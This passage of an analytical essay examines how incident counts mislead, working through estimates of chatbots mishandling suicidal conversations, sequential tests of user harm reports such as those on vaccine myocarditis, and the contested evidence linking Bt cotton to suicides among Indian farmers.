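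*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which examined 1,901 incidents, notes that incident counts drawn from the media over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. The absence of entries about a small firm's chatbot in Indonesia is therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

### What a raw count combines

A count of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

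The last factor is *reporting propensity*, the chance that a harm ends up in the data if it occurs. A rise in any of the three factors can raise the count, so we can't tell from the count alone which one rose.

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but removing duplicates and stories about no particular case left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. Duplicates are common in the monitor because it adds articles to an event for only four days, so a later article about the same death, for instance when the family sues, is likely to become a new entry.

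A search of the AI Incident Database found two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. With numbers this small, chance could plausibly explain the increase. If the expected number of recorded cases had been the same in both years, six or more of the eight would still fall in 2025 about one time in seven.

If the rise was real, two explanations fit the six cases equally well. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the number of conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm also tripled, so cases would be expected to triple if the danger per conversation and the likelihood of reporting had stayed the same. But they also estimate that bad answers became much less common per conversation. If deaths followed bad answers, cases should have risen by a factor of only about 1.7, and the rest of the increase would come from fuller reporting.

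Incidents can become more or less likely to be reported over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, notes that public attention to AI increases reports just as use is growing, which creates a misleading correlation between the two. Later, as AI becomes routine, newspapers may stop covering failures they would once have reported. The OECD says on its monitor's website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is no better than the count as a measure of danger, because a wave of product launches would add to AI news and lower the share without making anyone safer.

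### A method for separating danger from use

Mengesha and colleagues try to deal with this by estimating harm and exposure separately. They first ask a question in a fixed form: among *these subjects* with *this opportunity for harm*, how many *harmful events* occur in *this period*? In their chatbot case, the subjects are conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harmful event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them, and the period is a calendar year. A question about teenagers, or about deaths, would have a different answer.

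They then estimate harm and exposure in two successive periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

1. A direct figure from an authoritative source, such as official crash filings.
2. An estimate that combines several partial sources.
3. A plausible range from experts.
4. No estimate, if the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100 or they cannot agree.

The weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure, sets the confidence in the result. Finally, they divide harm by exposure and place the trend in one of four categories:

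| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

If they can't establish one of the trends, they call the case unclassifiable. The name "mitigating" is slightly comforting, though they acknowledge that total harm can still be growing in that category.

For the chatbot case they had only second-tier evidence. They took published figures for ChatGPT's weekly users, estimated that 18% were American, and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. Next they applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For 2024 this works out as roughly 51 million weekly users on average:

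51 million × 0.15% × 52 weeks ≈ 4 million conversations

The same calculation for 2025 gives about 12 million. They then multiplied these counts by the share of such conversations in which the chatbot answers badly. Using OpenAI's test results, they estimated this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. That gave 2.4 million badly answered conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

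Failures per conversation therefore fell from 2.4/4 = 0.60 to 4/12 = 0.33. The paper gives the change as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but that fraction is inverted, and 3/1.7 is about 1.8. The correct ratio is the growth in harm divided by the growth in exposure, 1.7/3 = 0.57, or 0.56 with unrounded figures. The case still belongs under "mitigating" because the failure rate fell to a little over half its earlier value.

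### How much of the improvement is real

The 0.15% figure cancels out of the failure rate because it multiplies both the failures and the conversations. If the true figure were 0.015% in both years, both totals would be ten times too high, but the failure rate would still have fallen from 0.60 to 0.33. The numbers of users nearly cancel too, because they affect only how much weight each month gets in the rate.

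The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation is essentially OpenAI's finding, averaged over the year, that newer versions of ChatGPT did better on its own tests. As the first section noted, those tests use deliberately hard conversations. If ordinary conversations go wrong a tenth as often as the test conversations, the totals are 240,000 and 400,000. OpenAI also published no test results for models before GPT-4o, so the 60% for early 2024 is an assumption. The clinicians who graded the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

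The direction of the change is more believable than its size. OpenAI estimates that the rate of unsatisfactory answers about self-harm and suicide also fell by 65% in real use as it rolled out the improved model and other safeguards. This is the company's measurement of its own product, but it doesn't depend on conversations chosen to be hard.

Other chatbots may not have improved at all. Mengesha and colleagues assume that these chatbots failed at the same rate as ChatGPT, though Google had published no comparable data on Gemini. They note that companion services such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with their users. If a third of the relevant conversations in 2025 were with other chatbots, and those chatbots still failed 60% of the time, there would have been about 5.1 million failures that year. The overall rate would have fallen only to 0.42, with no improvement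 for users of the other chatbots.

Annual totals also hide a reversal within 2025. Total failures were higher that year than in 2024, but the paper's inputs, with user growth spread evenly over the year, give a peak of over 600,000 failed conversations in July. The number dropped to about 230,000 in August, when GPT-5 came out, and to about 125,000 in December. The December figure is slightly lower than the one for January 2024, when chatbots had about a seventh as many weekly users. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method makes a spike followed by a reversal look like steady change.

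They also ran a simulation to allow for errors in the totals, guessing that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave a weight of 59% to "mitigating", 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to "escalating". However, the simulation varies the four totals independently, although the harm totals are the exposure totals multiplied by a failure rate and so share many of the same errors. It therefore overstates the uncertainty from errors that cancel. The guessed factors may also be too small for the failure rates, which all come from one company's tests.

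Even perfect figures would measure bad answers, not injuries or deaths. A user may ignore a very bad answer or come to harm after a good one. Nobody has measured how often a bad answer leads to self-harm that would not otherwise have happened, so these figures can't show whether chatbots caused more or fewer deaths in 2025 than in 2024.

### Comparing the 0.15% with surveys

OpenAI's figure would be more informative alongside the rate of suicide planning in the general population. In the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, a large US government survey, about 1.4% of adults in 2023 said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. This is about nine times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year, while OpenAI's figure covers a week.

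Whether ChatGPT's users look unusual depends on how long people spend planning. If each person who reported planning in the survey did so within a single week, about 0.03% of adults would be planning in any given week, and OpenAI's figure would be more than five times as high. If each person's planning lasted three months, the weekly figure would be 0.35%, and OpenAI's would be less than half of that. The two figures would match if planning lasted five or six weeks, but the survey's yearly percentage doesn't show how long it lasted.

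The two figures also count different things. The survey relies on what American adults report about themselves, while OpenAI looks for signs of planning or intent in conversations worldwide. OpenAI's count misses the many people in crisis who never mention it to ChatGPT. It also includes some false positives, which OpenAI says it has to tolerate to catch a useful share of the real cases. When real cases are rare, even a low error rate can make false positives a large share of the count. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 users show such signs, and OpenAI's system detects 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,400 of the others, or about 70 people, the total is about 150, or 0.15%, and nearly half of those flagged are mistakes.

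So the 0.15% doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are more suicidal than other people, or less.

### How a prevalence figure became a count of harms

OpenAI published its figures to show how common distress was among its users. Both databases ended up treating them as evidence of harm.

Mengesha and colleagues had a language model go through the AI Incident Database and estimate how many harms each matching entry contained. The total rose from two for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two composite stories, which are entries that cover a general pattern instead of a single event. One reported OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harms such as suicide and self-harm. Neither contained thousands of documented cases of a chatbot harming someone.

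The mistake matters because Mengesha and colleagues use recorded incidents as a lower bound, reasoning that true harm can't be less than what is on record. This works for car crashes, which can be counted directly. With suicide, an entry records an allegation that a chatbot contributed, so even a perfect count of entries could exceed the number of deaths that chatbots caused. The inflated bound had little effect here because it was still far below their main estimate of 4 million.

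The OECD monitor contains a more direct error. Its entry *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* collects ten articles from five days in November 2025, including opinion pieces and two copies of the same fact-check. One article reported OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of mania or psychosis each week. The automatic note on it describes OpenAI's data as showing "a direct or indirect causal link" between ChatGPT and serious harm to health. The data do not show a causal link, because they include no comparison group. The article also mentioned hospitalisations and deaths, which may be why the model labelled it an incident, but those were individual cases, and OpenAI's estimate added no evidence that ChatGPT had caused them.

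The monitor's definitions make this sort of mistake easy. An event counts as an incident only if AI "directly or indirectly" led to harm, and the model has no label for a story about harm whose cause is unknown.

### Testing reports from users as they arrive

Users can also report harms directly, as patients report side effects of medicines. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed a statistical test that checks whether some group of users sends in far more than its share of such reports.

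The test needs four inputs: a list of groups (such as men aged 18 to 29), each group's share of all users, each report as it arrives, and a factor β that sets how over-represented a group must be to cause concern. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 2, the test checks for convincing evidence that the group sends more than 20% of reports.

Looking after every report creates a problem. Someone who runs an ordinary test again and again will eventually get a false alarm by luck, and someone who watches dozens of groups will get one sooner. In the simplest version of their test, Dai and colleagues therefore demand an extra margin. After t reports, the alarm goes off for a group with share m of all users when its number of reports reaches

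tβm + ½√(2.07 t ln(G(2 + log₂ t)² / α))

where G is the number of groups and α is the acceptable chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. With 29 groups and α = 0.1, the group in the example needs 43 of the first 100 reports to set off the alarm. After 1,000 reports it needs 275, or less than 28%, because luck matters less as evidence builds up.

A second version uses imaginary bets. For each group, a gambler starts with one dollar and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair or unfavorable to the gambler if the group were not over-represented. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the group is over-represented. The alarm goes off when a gambler's money reaches G/α, here 290 dollars. This version usually needs fewer reports than the first and gives the same protection against false alarms.

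An alarm shows only that a group is over-represented among *reports*. To conclude anything about harm, one must also assume something about how often people report it. Suppose the test flags a group at β = 1.75, and its members send at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average user. Then the group suffers harm at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times as often as average.

Dai and colleagues tested this on American mortgage data, which showed who had been turned down, and simulated who would complain. They looked for groups whose members were often refused despite healthy finances. When people with weak finances complained most, the test flagged groups sooner, but those groups tended to be less harmed. In one such setup, with a faster but less strict version of the test, the first group flagged was on average only 5% worse off than the typical applicant.

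### An alarm that was right

In early 2021, doctors described patients who had developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Reports also reached the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, a US government database that takes voluntary reports from patients and mandatory ones from manufacturers and health professionals. Later studies confirmed that the vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis and that young men were the most affected.

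Dai and colleagues replayed the reports in the order they arrived, with 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β = 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. The simpler test flagged them after 69 reports, five days later. Both tests flagged boys aged 12 to 17 in May, the month regulators first authorised a vaccine for 12- to 15-year-olds.

The replay has the benefit of hindsight, since the people who ran it already knew to look at myocarditis. A safety team watching 1,000 different symptoms would have to guard against 1,000 times as many false alarms. In the betting version, this raises the winnings required for an alarm from 290 dollars to 290,000 dollars. But winnings multiply from bet to bet, so reaching the higher amount would take only a little over twice as many reports, which would have delayed the alarm but not prevented it.

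The alarm alone did not establish that the vaccine was the cause. Everyone in the reference population had been vaccinated, so the test compared some vaccinated people with others. If young men got myocarditis more often than other people anyway, they would have been over-represented even if the vaccine were harmless. Researchers established that the vaccine was the cause by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people. In Israel, for instance, they used health records to match the two groups and found myocarditis about three times as often in the vaccinated group.

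This was easier than it would be for chatbots because myocarditis is rare, doctors can diagnose it, and cases after vaccination usually appear within days. The government also knew roughly how many people of each age and sex had been vaccinated. Depression is common, builds up slowly and has many other causes, and outsiders have no good figures on who uses which chatbot for how long. Few laws require anyone to report such harms.

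User reports could be more useful for comparing versions of a chatbot. If one version handled 30% of conversations but drew 60% of the reports of dangerous answers, its maker would have good reason to investigate, provided that similar people used each version for similar purposes. The base rate of distress would then be about the same for each version, so it could not explain the gap. Publicity could still produce a false alarm if a lawsuit over one version prompted its users to report problems that users of another version would not report.

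## Suicide among Indian farmers before and after Bt cotton

Indian police have recorded suicides by occupation since the mid-1990s, several years before Bt cotton went on official sale. Researchers therefore have a national count of the harm from before the technology was officially sold, which they lack for chatbots. But the police don't record which crops the farmers grew, so anyone who uses their figures has to infer what happened to cotton farmers from what happened to farmers in general. Much of the disagreement comes from that inference.

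### What the police figures record

District police report suicides to state bureaux, and the National Crime Records Bureau collects the figures. According to Plewis, it counted 12,071 suicides among men and 1,956 among women in the category "self-employed farming/agriculture" for 2011. The Bureau lists hired farm labourers separately, and Plewis leaves them out because they don't choose the seed or borrow money to buy it.

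The police miss some suicides because families fear stigma and prosecution. The best check is a survey that Vikram Patel and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2012. They examined a nationally representative sample of 95,335 deaths from 2001 to 2003 and judged 2,684 to be suicides. Plewis compared this survey with the police figures for the nine states that grow nearly all of India's cotton. The survey's projection for 2010 was 35% higher than the police count for men and 47% higher for women. For 2001 to 2003, the years the survey covered, the gap was 3% for men and 13% for women. Plewis suspects, though, that the survey's weights, which came from the 1991 census, were out of date.

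The two sources largely agree on which states have high rates. Kennedy and King (2014), in *The political economy of farmers' suicides in India*, found a correlation of 0.95 between them. This supports comparisons between states, but it doesn't show that the police missed the same share of suicides every year, which matters for measuring a trend.

The number of farmers is also in dispute. For the nine cotton states in 2011, the population census gives 41.3 million male farmers, and Plewis's estimate from a separate census of farm holdings is 43.1 million. These totals are close, but the state figures can differ widely. In Punjab, the population census gives 77% more male farmers than the holdings estimate, and in Andhra Pradesh it gives 31% fewer. The number of farmers in Andhra Pradesh also rises in one source and falls in the other. The population census counts three times as many female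 farmers as the holdings estimate, partly because it includes women who work unpaid on a farm run by a male relative.

The number of farmers' suicides also depends on who counts as a farmer at death. Kennedy and King point out that struggling farmers often take wage work or give up their land. If expensive seed ruined a farmer and he became a labourer before killing himself, his death would not be counted as a farmer's suicide.

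With so much room for choice, people disagree about whether Indian farmers are at unusual risk. *Generating toxic landscapes*, a study of cotton farmers in the southern state of Telangana, quotes a suicide rate 47% above the national average. Plewis finds that male farmers in the nine states had a slightly lower rate than other men in 2001 and a clearly lower one in 2011. Part of the disagreement comes from the comparison group. Most farmers are adult men, so their rate looks higher when compared with the whole population, which includes children and as many women as men, than when compared with other adult men. The answer also varies by state. *Economic Distress and Farmer Suicides in India* (Hebous and Klonner, 2014) reports that farmers accounted for 28% of suicides in Maharashtra in 2004, though farming was the main occupation of only 20% of its people. In neighbouring Karnataka, farmers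 accounted for 16% of suicides and 26% of people.

The series also has a break near the end. Gutierrez, Ponti and colleagues (2020), in *Bio-economics of Indian hybrid Bt cotton and farmer suicides*, discarded all data after 2014 because the recording method had changed and the new figures did not match the old ones. Comparing the 14,027 farmer suicides of 2011 with the official figure of 11,290 for 2022, quoted by Noronha (2024), therefore can't prove that suicides fell.

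### In Maharashtra, most of the rise came before the seed

Gruère and Sengupta based their finding of no "resurgence" on the police counts for each state from 1997 to 2007. An article on ZNetwork, a left-wing website, concluded from the same counts that 2002–07 was worse than 1997–2001. Both claims are right, because the national count was already rising before 2002 and levelled off a few years later, which gave the later period a higher average without a new surge.

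Maharashtra had more farmer suicides than any other state, and its figures are the most useful for checking the timing. The police counts in the table come from SourceWatch's *Indian Farmer Suicides* for 1997 and 2006, Hebous and Klonner for 2004, ZNetwork for 2005 and 2007, and Plewis for 2011. The Bt shares also come from Plewis.

| Year | Farmer suicides in Maharashtra | Share of the state's cotton land under Bt |
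|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 1,917 | 0% |
| 2004 | 4,147 | 7% |
| 2005 | 3,926 | 21% |
| 2006 | 4,453 | 59% |
| 2007 | 4,238 | 88% |
| 2011 | 3,337 | 96% |

Nearly nine-tenths of the increase in farmer suicides between 1997 and 2006 had already happened by 2004, when Bt seed covered 7% of the cotton land. *Farmers' suicide*, a review covering several countries, reports a similar rise in the age-adjusted suicide rate among male farmers in Maharashtra, from 17 per 100,000 in 1995 to 53 in 2004. Bt cotton can't have caused more than a small part of the rise. Some farmers planted illegal Bt seed before the official launch, so the starting date is uncertain, but this was reported mainly in Gujarat, where the suicide rate was falling.

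The fall after 2006 is weaker evidence that the seed helped. The prime minister visited the worst-hit part of Maharashtra in mid-2006, and the region received relief packages worth about a billion dollars, which could have prevented some suicides. Hebous and Klonner note that relief can also change how accurately officials record farmers' deaths, since some of the money goes to bereaved families.

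Gruère and Sengupta's analysis has other weaknesses, most of which Plewis lists. They used numbers of deaths rather than rates, so a change in the number of farmers could mislead them. They did not separate men from women, and they left out the three northern cotton states. Their figures for Madhya Pradesh also drop artificially between 2005 and 2006, because the earlier figures seem to include Chhattisgarh, which became a separate state in 2000.

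None of this supports the claim of a great surge. It matters more for the possibility of a local, indirect effect, which Gruère and Sengupta left open, because state totals can hardly detect one. If a bad season with Bt seed had led to 100 extra suicides in two districts of Maharashtra, the state's total for 2007 would have been only about 2% higher, whereas the total changed by 13% between 2005 and 2006 alone.

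### Plewis's trends in nine states

Plewis tried to do better by using suicide rates, separating men from women and covering all nine cotton states from 1996 to 2011. For male farmers in each state, he fitted a straight line, a curve with one bend, a logarithmic curve and a flat line to the yearly rates, and kept whichever fitted best after a penalty for complexity. He repeated this under three assumptions about the number of farmers and trusted only patterns that held under all three.

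| State | Share of farmers growing cotton | Male farmer suicides, 2011 | Trend in the male rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andhra Pradesh | 10% | 1,822 | Rising, no clear change after Bt |
| Gujarat | 26% | 473 | Falling, no clear change after Bt |
| Haryana | 15% | 350 | Rising, no clear change after Bt |
| Karnataka | 5% | 1,694 | None |
| Madhya Pradesh | 7% | 1,132 | None consistent, perhaps falling after 2002 |
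| Maharashtra | 20% | 3,093 | Rising to 2005, then falling |
| Punjab | 26% | 94 | Falling to about 2004, then rising |
| Rajasthan | 6% | 224 | None |
| Tamil Nadu | 7% | 482 | None |

For the nine states together, the best fit for men was a curve with one bend. If *t* is the number of years since 2002, the logarithm of the rate follows

0.025*t* − 0.0047*t*² + a constant

which peaks at *t* = 0.025 / (2 × 0.0047), or about 2.7, towards the end of 2004. On this curve the rate rose by about 40% from 1996 to the peak and then fell by about 17% by 2011. Women farmers had a higher rate than men in 2001, but theirs fell throughout, and by 2009 the two were about the same. Plewis concludes that the data don't support the claim that Bt cotton raised farmer suicides, and that "if anything the reverse is true".

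The first part of this conclusion is much better supported than the second. In a full interrupted time series, a researcher estimates the trend before a change and tests whether it shifted afterwards. Plewis does this for cotton yields, but his curves for suicide contain no term for Bt cotton. They show when the rate turned, and anything else that changed in about 2005 would fit the turn equally well. He also had at most 16 yearly observations per state, and Bt seed took several years to spread, so he had no clear date at which to test for a shift.

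The fall also depends on the police missing a constant share of deaths. Plewis multiplies every year's male count by 1.35, which changes the level of the curve but not its shape. In The Conversation he gives the resulting rates as 31.7 per 100,000 in 2001 and 29.3 in 2011. If the right multiplier was instead 1.03 at the start of the decade, as the survey's own years suggest, and 1.35 at the end, the 2001 rate would be 24.2 and the small fall would become a rise of about a fifth. The higher multiplier comes from a projection, not a second survey, so there is no good evidence that the undercount grew like this, but the data can't rule it out.

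Suicide among farmers rose in Punjab and fell in Maharashtra, even though Bt seed took over about equally in both states. Critics of Bt cotton could therefore cite Punjab, and defenders could cite Maharashtra. Plewis suggests that the difference may be economic, because he estimates that cotton yields rose with Bt in Maharashtra and fell in Punjab, though he accepts that this could be coincidence. I would be cautious about drawing conclusions from Punjab.

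In 2011 the police counted only 94 suicides among its male farmers. Plewis also had trouble getting his model to work there and dropped 2004 as an outlier. Even after the later rise, the fitted rate was still below its 1996 level.

### How cotton growers disappear in a state's total

Most farmers in these states don't grow cotton, which makes it easier to miss any harm from Bt cotton in the suicide data. Plewis argues that this strengthens his conclusion, because "any suicide signal from growing Bt cotton has to compete with the noise" from everyone else. His argument would work if he had found an effect, since it would have to be large to show through so much noise, but he found no sign of harm.

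The size of the problem is easy to work out. If cotton growers start with the same suicide rate as other farmers, then

rise in the state's rate = share of farmers growing cotton × share of cotton that is Bt × (RR − 1)

where RR is the relative risk for a farmer who plants Bt seed. In Maharashtra, Plewis puts the share growing cotton at 20% and the average Bt share since 2002 at 56%. If Bt seed raised a grower's risk by 20%, the state's rate would rise by 0.20 × 0.56 × 0.20, or about 2%.

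| Share of Maharashtra's farmers growing cotton | Bt share of cotton | Rise in a Bt grower's risk | Rise in the state's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | 96% | 20% | 4% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 11% |
| 90% | 56% | 20% | 10% |

Nobody could detect a 2% rise in a series that jumps by 13% in a year. Yet with Bt cotton on 96% of the cotton land, as in 2011, the same 20% increase in risk would mean about 120 extra deaths in Maharashtra that year. Plewis's method could probably detect a doubling of the risk in Maharashtra, but it might miss a doubling in Karnataka, where only 5% of farmers grow cotton.

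The last row of the table uses a very different figure. Gutierrez, Ponti and colleagues (2015) write in *Deconstructing Indian cotton* that about 90% of Maharashtra's farmers grow some cotton. If so, Plewis's test is much stronger than it looks. But their 2020 paper is hard to reconcile with that figure. It multiplies farmer suicides by the share of farmers growing cotton, and estimates 22,763 suicides among cotton farmers in five states, including Maharashtra, over 16 years. Maharashtra alone had 20,101 farmer suicides in just five of those years (2004 to 2007 and 2011), and 90% of those would be about 18,000. That leaves fewer than 5,000 for Maharashtra's other 11 years and all 16 years in the other four states. Hebous and Klonner found that cotton took up only 15 to 20% of Maharashtra's farmland, although the figure was 47% in Vidarbha, its main cotton region. Plewis's 20% seems closer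 for the state as a whole.

The same arithmetic limits how much Bt cotton can have reduced suicides. On Plewis's figures, about one in eight farmers in the nine states grows cotton. Even if Bt seed had prevented every suicide among the farmers who adopted it after 2004, the overall male suicide rate would have fallen by roughly a tenth, but it fell by 17%. Something else must have contributed, unless cotton growers started with a much higher suicide rate than other farmers.

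*The human health benefits from GM crops* makes a much stronger claim than Plewis. It extends the earlier upward trend in farmer suicides, notes that the actual figure for 2007 was 25% below the projected trend, and credits Bt cotton with preventing at least 75,000 suicides. With around 18,000 actual suicides a year, a 25% shortfall is about 6,000 deaths, so reaching 75,000 would take more than 12 years at that rate, and the counts the paper cites stop in 2007. The calculation also assumes that suicides would otherwise have kept rising in a straight line, and that Bt cotton alone prevented this.

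### A regression that found more suicides with more Bt cotton

Gutierrez and colleagues are ecologists and agricultural scientists who think that Bt cotton was a poor choice for India's rain-fed farms. In their account, heavy insecticide use had created the bollworm problem that the seed was meant to solve, and small farmers with low and unreliable yields could not afford the seed. Their 2015 paper tests the link to suicide with yearly police counts for Andhra Pradesh, Gujarat, Karnataka and Maharashtra from 2001 to 2010. These add up to 86,607 farmer suicides in 40 state-years, where a state-year is one state in one year. Their main equation is

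suicides = 14,056 − 6,933 × farm size − 2.067 × yield + 0.3029 × Bt area

Farm size is the state's average in hectares, and Bt area is in thousands of hectares. Yield is in kilograms of cotton per hectare, estimated by a computer model of how ordinary cotton would grow in that year's weather. The Bt coefficient is 2.84 times its standard error, so by the usual test chance would be an unlikely explanation.

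Taken literally, the equation implies a large effect. At the average Bt area of 743.4 thousand hectares, the effect is 743.4 × 0.3029, or about 225 deaths per state-year, out of an average of 2,165. That is about a tenth of all farmer suicides in these states, or about 9,000 over the decade.

There are good reasons not to take it literally. The paper's abstract refers to suicide *rates*, but the equation uses numbers of deaths. A state with more farmers will tend to have both more suicides and more land under Bt cotton, even if the seed is harmless. The equation has no term for the number of farmers, although Maharashtra has about twice as many as Karnataka.

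The farm-size figure causes a different problem. It comes from a single year, 2008–09, so each state has the same value in every year. The figure therefore also picks up any other lasting difference among the four states that happens to correlate with farm size. The result makes little sense as an effect of farm size alone. It implies that increasing the average farm size by a tenth of a hectare would mean nearly 700 fewer suicides a year, and that at an average of 1.9 hectares, with yield and Bt area unchanged, there would be none.

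It would be better to use fixed effects, which compare each state only with itself over time. The usual test also treats the 40 state-years as independent observations, although a state's suicides in one year are usually close to those of the year before. With only four states, the real uncertainty is probably much larger than the paper's figures suggest.

The result also depends on which variables are included. Neither Bt area nor the share of cotton land under Bt was a statistically significant predictor of suicides on its own. Bt area became significant only once farm size and yield were also in the equation. The strongest single predictor was the share of a state's land under rain-fed cotton, which Gutierrez and colleagues left out of their final equation. The t value reported for that share, 15.64, implies that it alone explains about 87% of the variation in suicides, more than the 76%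 explained by the final equation.

On Plewis's figures, about 6% of farmers in these four states planted Bt cotton in an average year. At the ordinary rate, they would account for about 120 deaths per state each year, so for the seed to cause another 225, it would have to nearly triple their risk. In Maharashtra, Bt cotton went from 7% to 96% of the cotton land. A tripling of risk should have raised the state's total by about a third over that period, but the total fell by a fifth. Other changes could have outweighed the seed's effect, but they would have had to cut suicides by about 40%.

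So the equation is weak evidence of harm. It also doesn't show that Bt cotton was safe for poor farmers on dry land, because it doesn't separate them from anyone else. Gutierrez and colleagues worry about these farmers most, but say they had to combine the data by state because the records of individual suicides lacked details such as farm size and whether the farmer grew cotton.

### The 2020 sequel

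Five years later, Gutierrez and colleagues extended the analysis to Madhya Pradesh and to the years 1999 to 2014. This time they estimated suicides among cotton farmers specifically, which produced the figure of 22,763. If 10% of a state's farmers grow cotton, the method assigns 10% of its farmer suicides to them.

This method assumes that cotton farmers die by suicide at the same rate as other farmers, which critics of Bt cotton deny. As a result, yearly changes in the estimate come largely from farmers who grew rice, soya or other crops. If suicides among cotton farmers had doubled while those among other farmers fell slightly, the method could have shown no change.

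They then divided estimated suicides by the area under cotton and compared this rate with costs, yields, rainfall and irrigation. The rate was higher where farmers spent more on Bt seed and insecticide, and lower where yields were higher, where more farmers irrigated, and where farmers spent more on fertiliser. This fits the idea that poor harvests and high costs drive some farmers to despair. However, the equation doesn't include how much Bt cotton farmers planted. The correlations also may not be causal. For example, farmers who can afford more fertiliser may simply be better off.

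The agricultural economist Matin Qaim, whose own research found large gains from Bt cotton, attacked the paper on the website of the Genetic Literacy Project, which generally favours biotechnology. His objections included its assumption that Bt seed cost farmers 53 dollars more per hectare. He put the difference at about 13 dollars, because hardly any Indian cotton farmers save their own seed. The paper's equation associates each extra rupee of seed cost per hectare with 0.033 more suicides per million hectares of cotton. At 70 rupees to the dollar, an extra 53 dollars would mean about 120 more suicides per million hectares, and an extra 13 dollars about 30. Even someone who trusted the equation would therefore need to establish how much more Bt seed cost before using it.

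*Correction to: Bio-economics of Indian hybrid Bt cotton and farmer suicides* (2020) only restores some rupee signs that the journal had printed as the Greek letter delta, so it doesn't affect any of this.

### When districts and years give opposite answers

All of these studies rely on ecological inference, which means drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups. These conclusions can be wrong, because a pattern between groups can differ from the pattern within them, or even be the reverse of it.

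Hebous and Klonner obtained police figures on suicides for 49 districts of Karnataka and Maharashtra from 1998 to 2004. Districts with more cotton had more suicides among male farmers. Each additional percentage point of farmland under cotton went with a suicide rate about 1.4% higher, though this could have been chance. But when they used fixed effects to compare each district with itself over time, the relationship reversed. Their main estimate is that a 1% increase in a district's cotton area went with a fall of about 0.65% in male farmer suicides.

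The likely explanation is that cotton districts have lasting disadvantages, such as dry land or poor access to credit, that raise suicides whatever people plant. Someone who compared only districts would blame the crop for the suicides. The second result doesn't prove that cotton protects farmers. They may plant more of it in years when they have money and feel hopeful, which would also explain the lower suicide rate.

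Some of this study's evidence is relevant to Bt cotton only by analogy. Its cotton result for Maharashtra uses figures that end in 2002, when Bt seed covered less than 1% of the state's cotton land, so the result describes ordinary cotton. But the reversal shows how little one can conclude from the 2015 equation of Gutierrez and colleagues, which mixes differences between four states with changes over time.

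The findings on poverty reversed in a similar way. Poorer districts had somewhat lower suicide rates among male farmers, but in Karnataka, when low rainfall raised a district's poverty rate by a tenth, suicides among male farmers rose by nearly 6%. Suicides among women in farm households fell by about 10%, which Hebous and Klonner can't fully explain. They used rainfall because farmers can't influence it, which helps separate the effect of poverty from other causes of suicide. However, rainfall predicted poverty too weakly in their small sample for the exact figures to be reliable. They found no such effect in Maharashtra, possibly because a public employment scheme there protected poor families in dry years.

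### Debt, small farms and heat

If Bt cotton did not cause most of the rise in suicides, something else did. Kennedy and King tested an explanation that many village studies had suggested, in which the people most at risk are farmers with less than a hectare, a cash crop such as cotton or coffee, and debts they can't repay. They compared 18 states or groups of states from 2001 to 2005. Male suicide rates varied enormously, from 6.3 per 100,000 in Bihar to 66.3 in Kerala, and three percentages together accounted for about 74% of the variation:

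- A percentage point more farmers with under a hectare went with 0.44 more suicides per 100,000 men.
- A percentage point more land under cash crops went with 0.52 more.
- A percentage point more farmers in debt went with 0.55 more.

Punjab and Gujarat were exceptions. Many farmers in Punjab were in debt and much of Gujarat's land was under cash crops, but both states had low suicide rates. They also had relatively few very small farms, so Kennedy and King suggest that farmers with more land could survive a bad year.

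Their title says that indebted cash-crop farmers with small holdings "explain" the differences between states, which is more than the data can show. The outcome is suicide among all men, including those in cities. The debt figures come from one survey in 2003 that counted any loan of 300 rupees (about 5 dollars) or more. The three percentages don't show whether the same people had small farms, cash crops and debts. The case-control studies of individual farmers are better evidence that debt matters, even though they rely on relatives' memories.

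These large differences existed when Bt cotton was new or absent, so the seed can't have created them, but they don't rule out that it did harm. Costly seed would be most dangerous for a farmer with half a hectare and a moneylender to repay, and a model that leaves out seed can't show whether the seed made his position worse.

Heat is another possible cause. According to *A systematic review of the association between climate change and suicidality*, Carleton (2017) found that high temperatures increased suicides in India, particularly during the growing season. Heat seems to raise suicide rates even where few people farm. The same review cites an increase of 0.7% in the United States and 2.1% in Mexico for each additional degree in a month's average temperature. But if heat in India acted only on people's moods or sleep, the season should matter much less, so the seasonal pattern suggests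 that ruined crops are part of the reason.

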